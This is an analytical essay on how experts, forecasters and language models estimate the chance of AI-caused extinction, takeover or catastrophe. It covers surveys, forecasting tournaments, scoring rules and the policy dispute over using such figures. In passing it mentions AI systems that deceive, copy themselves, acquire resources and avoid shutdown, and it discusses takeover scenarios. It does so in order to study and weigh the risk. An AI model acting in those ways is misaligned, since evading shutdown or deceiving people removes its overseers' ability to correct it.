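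The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in the 2016 and 2022 versions of the survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the public learned about ChatGPT, yet this median didn't change. Researchers may have considered the news and concluded that the danger was the same. It seems at least as likely that many people answer "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

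### The dispute over bias

In January 2024, *Scientific American* published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Its main criticism was that the survey's questions reflected the outlook of people already worried about existential risk, and so pushed the answers towards alarm. Such critics have another reason for suspicion, because the survey's funding came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on existential risk.

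AI Impacts, which led the survey, has a fairly good reply to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although they linked to earlier surveys. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners can't have been a large share. The group also compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry and those with over 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but neither working in industry nor seniority affected people's answers much.

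These checks can't show what the 85% who didn't respond thought. The share of everyone invited who would have given a probability of 10% or more on the first wording could be anywhere from about 7%, if no non-respondents would have done so, to about 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is realistic, and the checks suggest that the true share isn't far from the observed 47%, but this conclusion rests on a judgement about people who never answered.

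The reply to the criticism of the questions is weaker. AI Impacts tried several wordings and got medians of 5% or 10% each time, which shows that the exact phrasing mattered little. But every version mentioned extinction. To find out whether that affected the answers, one would have to ask researchers about AI without mentioning extinction.

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes how a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, while 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% disempowerment. Together, these four categories cover at most about a tenth of the answers, since some answers may fall under more than one. By comparison, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse and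 8.8% misinformation.

The data support Karanam's conclusion that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. They don't show that researchers think the risk is negligible, because the question was about their greatest worry, not about probabilities. A person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Many respondents to the 2023 survey seem to have thought this way. A majority gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or a similar disaster, while 86% of those asked said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

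The two surveys suggest that many researchers rarely think about extinction until someone asks them for an estimate of the risk. They usually give one, but they may have thought of it only a few seconds earlier.

### Who gets into the sample

The median of 25% came from 59 people who had accepted invitations to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. They answered in February 2026 and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question was about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and did not mention AI, so the answers could include the risk from nuclear war or a pandemic.

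People who think a danger is large are more likely to spend their careers on it. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 40% and the other 900 put it at 4%. The average is 7.6%. If 20 of the worried researchers and 9 of the others go into AI safety, the average among those 29 is about 29%, although nobody has changed their mind. A poll of only those 29 would give an average estimate nearly four times as high as a poll of all 1,000.

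The invitations narrowed the group further. In an online discussion of the poll, a critic from the field said the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas, which the critic guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic added that guests had received memos arguing for some of the priorities they then favoured in the poll. One organiser replied that many guests probably took the poll before reading the memos. The memos bear more directly on the answers about priorities than on the probabilities, but people who read the same arguments may also reach similar estimates.

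Selection can also make AI researchers, as a group, less worried about the risk. Someone who thought that building advanced AI had an even chance of killing everyone might well leave AI research, or never enter it. People whose income depends on a technology also have a reason to believe it is safe. A sample of AI researchers is therefore not a neutral standard for measuring the bias of AI safety researchers.

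National security officials belong to neither camp. DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026) covers a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials saw at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI. The full report, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, is based on 111 respondents. A majority of them thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe equalled or exceeded what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the project. The respondents know how governments handle dangerous technology, but most presumably know less than AI researchers about how AI systems work.

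Knowing how AI works also doesn't make someone good at predicting it. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Three years later, a Claude model proved VP ≠ VNP. The researchers were wrong by decades on a question much closer to their expertise than human extinction is. They underestimated AI's abilities, but we can't infer from this whether they also underestimated the danger.

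### Catastrophes of different sizes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave estimates anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revised their own. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. "Dangerous capabilities", such as deception and weapons design, had the highest estimate, 21.5%. With practical safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10% and all 24 exceeded 5%.

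In this study, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these numbers are less alarming than they sound beside a 5% chance of extinction with no deadline. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in 2005, and covid-19 killed over a million people in the United States alone, but neither came close to blocking civilisation's progress.

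The definition also includes harms that could be permanent, such as authoritarian lock-in. Because all of these count as "catastrophic", readers cannot tell from the 21.5% how likely the experts thought an expensive cyberattack was and how likely they thought the end of human self-government was. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10%, and that the figures are degrees of belief.

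Nor can one simply combine the 18 risks. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 85%.

These categories overlap heavily, since an AI system that helped someone design a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The combined figure could be anywhere from 21.5% upwards. The low threshold is useful because losses of $100 billion are common enough that people may be able to judge by the end of 2030 whether the experts were roughly right, which no one can do for a forecast of extinction.

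| Who answered | What they were asked about | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Until 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
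| Over 4,000 AI researchers, in the London survey | Their greatest worry about AI | None | 3.4% of coded answers named existential risk |

Even when two groups answered nearly the same question, they may have understood it differently. One of the 59 leaders put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, adding that this would not necessarily make the future bad. Another decided not to count a future in which people deliberately hand power to successors who share many of their values. The two disagreed partly about what counts as a loss, as Moravec and his critics do, which readers can't tell from a percentage.

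Other polls ask about attitudes instead of probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted in three years of rapid progress, but the questions and samples also differ. Support for slowing down also reveals little about how large a risk someone sees. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might consider that enough reason to stop, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose slowing down because they think it would only let a more reckless developer take the lead.

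The public's answers are even vaguer than the experts'. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Nobody can compare this with an expert's estimate of 5% without knowing what each respondent meant by "moderate".

### Individuals' estimates

People can agree on a vague description of a risk while having different odds in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In September 2026, Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.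 Two months later he made a claim that is easier to dispute, putting the chance of a takeover within a year at about 10%.

Other well-known estimates refer to different outcomes and periods, even where the numbers look similar. In the same month as Christiano's warning, Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Common Dreams also quoted him as saying that the risk from present models is low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, disagree about the risk.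 Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years at 10–20%, while LeCun thinks an asteroid is more likely to do so.

| Person | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | None stated | About 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | AI advances beyond present models | More than 10% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | Thirty years | None stated | 10–20% |
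| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| LeCun | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | None stated | Usually listed as below 0.01% |

Christiano and Hubinger both said roughly 10%, but Hubinger's figure covers a decade. Spread evenly, it is only about 1% a year, whereas a constant risk of 10% a year would add up to 65% over ten years. Hubinger's outcome is also narrower than a takeover, which people could survive. The two could therefore agree completely about the next ten years if they expected most of the danger to come soon and most takeovers to leave survivors, but they could also disagree a great deal.

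LeCun's number is even less precise. The 0.01% usually listed for him does not match his comparison with asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that asteroids and comets have about a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, which is a hundredth of 0.01%.

Time horizons also change when people repeat the figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, first quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly, then describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030. Shendruk mainly objects that the percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support, but Hubinger presented it as a personal credence, not a measurement.

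Christiano's 2023 post *My views on "doom"* shows how much an estimate of AI risk depends on the outcome chosen. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46%. Any of these could be listed as his P(doom). He warned that the figures were good to about half a significant figure and changed from day to day, often without new evidence.

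In a 2025 podcast interview, Hinton said that his 10–20% estimate of the risk was "just gut", based on the thought that people are still the ones making these systems and are quite ingenious. He had previously explained that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure because other people he respected were less worried. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but anyone who then averages Hinton's published figure with those of the same people counts their views twice.

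### Agreement among 241 language models

Kauk's poll of language models is an extreme case of this problem. In November 2026, he asked 241 models from 33 developers the first of Grace and colleagues' extinction questions, word for word, five times each, and averaged each model's answers. The median of these averages was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

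Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and their developers trained them in similar ways. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Their agreement is therefore less impressive than it would be among 241 experts who had reached the same figures separately. The mean answer is 10.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but the formula for that margin assumes independent answers.

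A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* answers is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than ten. The agreement itself can't reveal the correlation, because models that had all found the truth would agree just as closely as models that had all copied the same mistake.

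Two of Kauk's findings do not look like simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates but raised the top of their ranges. More capable models might estimate the risk more accurately, or they might have been trained on more of what worried people have written about it. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data, which would help to separate these explanations.

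People also copy one another, and experts on AI risk read the same reports, attend the same meetings and know one another's estimates. The Delphi method deliberately shows participants other people's answers between rounds. This can correct misunderstandings, but it also makes agreement in the last round weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first. The researchers surveyed in 2023 cannot all have been repeating one source, since their answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

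## Forecasting tournaments and the dispute over using their numbers

People who answer a survey about AI risk usually spend a few minutes on it and never learn how well they did. A forecasting tournament asks for probabilities on many questions and scores them as the results come in. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. The best forecasters have the lowest average score over many questions.

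A superforecaster is someone with an exceptionally good record in such tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which used it for the top 2% of its participants (Longterm Wiki). The project won a geopolitical forecasting competition held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts.

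Those questions had answers within a year or two. Ezra Karger, an economist who now runs the Forecasting Research Institute with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, also says in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions about events whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. The probability of human extinction by 2100 is far outside that range.

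### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. They first forecast alone, then argued in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

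A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters and for the 30 or so AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
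| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and for 2030 it was 200 times as high. The tournament's definitions don't include disempowerment, so they wouldn't count AI systems taking over the world and leaving eight billion people comfortable but powerless. Its figures therefore cover only part of what people mean by AI blocking civilisation's progress.

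Individual forecasts differed much more than the medians did. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest forecast was about 100 billion times the lowest. That ratio overstates the disagreement, because no practical decision depends on whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion. The difference between 0.25% and 12% does matter, and the experts who disagreed by that much had studied the same subject and spent months on the same questions.

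Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers say this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing faint evidence about the future, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought and risked little embarrassment from being wrong about 2100. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

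Others blame the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought participants spread their efforts to persuade each other too thinly over 59 questions. In his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. But when the institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most of them kept their forecasts.

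The sample was also unusual. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect who signed up and stayed, as well as what experts know.

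### Accuracy so far

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

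Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, and their accuracy over all 38 questions was nearly identical, so the results do not clearly favour the experts' views on extinction. Individuals in either group did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Most importantly for estimates of AI risk, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the long-run dangers. The most accurate quarter were not systematically more or less worried than the rest.

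Other forecasters with strong records disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. Samotsvety Forecasting, a small group that includes some superforecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, and the group says its membership leans somewhat towards effective altruism. Even so, anyone who trusts forecasters with good records has to choose among them.

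Superforecasters who now expect faster AI progress have a reason to raise their risk estimates, based on their own earlier answers. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Agreement about when AGI arrives would therefore reduce the ratio between the two medians from about nine to six but widen the gap in percentage points, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives.

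### Sceptics and worried experts compare reasons

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI, rather than because of the debate.

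The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

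Such a small effect may seem odd, since the sceptics said that a positive finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave that finding only about a 1% chance. Present beliefs have to equal the average of possible future beliefs, so if *x* is their estimate after no such finding,

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*,

which makes *x* about 0.09%. The sceptics therefore expected to reach 2030 thinking almost exactly what they thought already. METR's later judgement that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not a very robust one, comes close to this crux without clearly settling it.

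The two groups' forecasts were closer on some other questions than in their headline figures. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including the population halving or very low well-being, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

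The forecast most relevant to AI dominance was the year when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also expected this to happen, but about four centuries later, which would give people far more time to prepare. Some participants would not have regarded it as a bad outcome.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining dispute partly to disagreements about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Different starting points lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Few observations before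 2030 could show which starting point is better, although participants said they would be influenced by whether their peers changed their minds.

This study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below a million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover followed by rapid economic growth would not count if enough people survived. Some of the "sceptics" and "worried" participants may therefore disagree less, or more, about disempowerment than about the outcome they debated.

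### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Only about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

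The median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematical questions. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, only a year after the paper came out. This fits the pattern of experts underestimating the pace of progress, although one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

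The panel's experts and superforecasters now expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they did nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the superforecasters moved more. Assuming AGI comes this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Both dates are for when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they are forecasts of opinion as well as of technology.

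The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers questions asked in May and June. The table gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will directly cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
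| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the AI experts gave in 2022, even though models have improved greatly since then. This is probably because the panel consists of different experts. Measuring how four years of progress changed expert opinion would require asking the same people again.

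The panel also considered smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters were the more worried group here, so they may doubt that AI will kill everyone without being especially optimistic about the technology.

### Why scoring cannot settle the matter

Suppose that two forecasters agree on everything except the risk of an AI takeover, which one puts at 1% per decade and the other at 10%. You think each is equally likely to be right. If a decade passes without a takeover, the odds in favour of the more worried forecaster fall from 1 to

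0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91.

This is a very small change, equivalent to lowering the probability that the worried forecaster is right from 50% to 48%. After *n* decades without a takeover, the odds that this forecaster is right are 0.91<sup>*n*</sup>, so they would take about 31 decades to reach 20 to 1 against. A takeover in any one decade would multiply the odds in the worried forecaster's favour by ten, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

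The tournament's own figures are closer together. The median AI expert gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving to 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 99.6%, so survival would be little evidence for one forecast over the other. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point. He had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, and lowered it only to 20–25% after reading the results.

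It might seem possible to identify good judges of small risks by their record on other rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two answer differently only about one event in a hundred. Using the Brier score, the cautious forecaster's average penalty is higher by

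0.01³ / 3,

or about one part in three million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that luck would hide such a small difference until each had made something like a trillion forecasts. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

That conclusion is too strong, because their two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and only the rare events would separate them. About 80,000 questions would then be enough, of which some 800 would concern events with a probability below 1%. An organiser with enough time could set 800 such questions. But they would test skill at judging events such as a government falling this month, and Narayanan and Kapoor also object that AI extinction is so unlike those events that the skill may not carry over. That objection would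 still apply.

Betting markets often combine opinions well, but they cannot pay out on human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100 should trade close to zero whether buyers think extinction is 90% likely or impossible, because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives has the opposite problem. It pays in every future where the owner or their heirs can spend the money, so buyers should value it as if survival were certain.

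Two people can avoid part of this difficulty by settling in advance. The sceptic pays the worried person now, and the worried person repays more later if the world is still there. If safe loans pay 4% a year, a lender who saw a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, and cared only about the average return, would ask for about 5.1%. But the terms would be hard to interpret, because lenders often add much more than that extra 1.1 percentage points to cover the risk that the borrower won't repay. People would still be alive to collect on a bet about disempowerment, but someone would have to decide whether it had happened, and money might no longer buy much that mattered.

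Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognised in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For dates after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. These predictions can be scored immediately, and some evidence suggests that people who do well at them are also more accurate in the short run. Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%.

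The superforecasters' higher scores may not be a good reason to believe the lower figures. They scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small group and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their scores could reflect either forecasting skill or familiarity with each other's views.

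### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting AI risk is a reasonable academic activity and may help companies or individuals, but they object to governments relying on it. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a trustworthy model, or pointing to a good track record. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI. There are no suitably similar past cases to count, and the problems with scoring undermine the appeal to track records.

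Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids to show what a trustworthy model looks like. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency changes with size, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture. This lets them estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any they have seen hit the Earth. No comparable model connects progress in AI to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might produce, such as AI cooling the planet so that computers run faster.

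Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, it owes an explanation to the people harmed by the ban, and a forecasters' estimate of 3% does not provide one. The numbers also convey little. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times smaller.

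They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Attendance figures for effective altruism meetups support this suspicion about the tournament's experts, but much less so about its superforecasters. Another of their arguments is that uncertain forecasters should answer near the top of their range when a scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. But as they explain in a note, such rules reward people for giving the mean of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should answer about 5%, an average that conceals how unsure they are.

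Another problem, raised by a reader of the essay, is that the risk depends on what people do about it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, governments would try to divert it, and a forecaster who expected them to succeed would give a low probability of disaster. It would be absurd to cite that figure as a reason not to divert the asteroid. Estimates of AI risk usually account for the safety work the forecaster expects, so a government can't use them to tell how much a new law would change the risk. It would need one estimate with the law and another without it.

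### Replies to the objection

Another reader replied that uncertainty is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies would raise it. They recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked why governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies would help if the risk were high.

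Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This principle is reasonable for a government considering a ban, but less convincing as a general rule about risk, because building a dangerous technology can also harm people who never agreed to it. Better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement, which is about who owes whom a justification.

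Karger's reply is that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. Suppose that a safety measure would halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. If the chance is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × $50 trillion. A measure costing $10 billion is worthwhile if

*p* > $10 billion / $50 trillion = 0.02%.

A government that rejects the measure after weighing expected costs and benefits is acting as if *p* were below 0.02%, even if it says it has no opinion about the probability. Stating a number at least allows critics to dispute it. A government that declines to give one is still making a choice, but it doesn't necessarily believe the risk is small. It could reject the measure for another reason, for example because it thinks public spending requires firmer evidence.

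A third reply is that people who disagree about the probability can still agree about what to do. In the 2022 tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. One sceptic in the later debate saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This argument holds for inexpensive precautions, but it is less convincing for a worldwide halt to AI development, which would cost a great deal if the risk were low.

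### Intervals of credence

When the evidence supports a range of answers equally well, a forecaster who gives a single number claims more than they know. The theory of imprecise probabilities lets them state an interval instead, such as 1–10%. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, someone with a precise credence of 5% would buy it for less than five cents and sell it for more than five. Someone with an interval of 1–10% would buy it for less than one cent and sell it for more than ten, but could refuse every price in between.

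An interval, unlike a vague answer, has definite consequences. If its ends are the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, then a measure that halves the risk of a $100 trillion loss prevents an expected loss of between $190 billion and $1.5 trillion.

| Cost of the measure | At 0.38% | At 3% | What the interval implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Adopt it |
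| $1 trillion | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile | Open |
| $10 trillion | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Reject it |

Deciding on the first or last measure doesn't require settling the dispute between experts and superforecasters. For anything costing between $190 billion and $1.5 trillion, the probabilities alone don't settle the decision. The dollar value of the loss is only illustrative. Someone who counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent would use a far larger figure, and could then justify almost any measure even with the lower probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

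Someone also has to choose the ends of the interval. The middle half of the AI experts' answers runs from 0.25% to 12%, which would not settle whether measures costing between $125 billion and $6 trillion are worthwhile. Including the lowest superforecasters' estimates would bring the bottom of the range close to zero, and then even the $10 billion measure would not be worthwhile across the whole range. Widening the interval to be safe makes it less informative. An interval from 0% to 100% would rule out nothing, and ordinary evidence could never narrow it.

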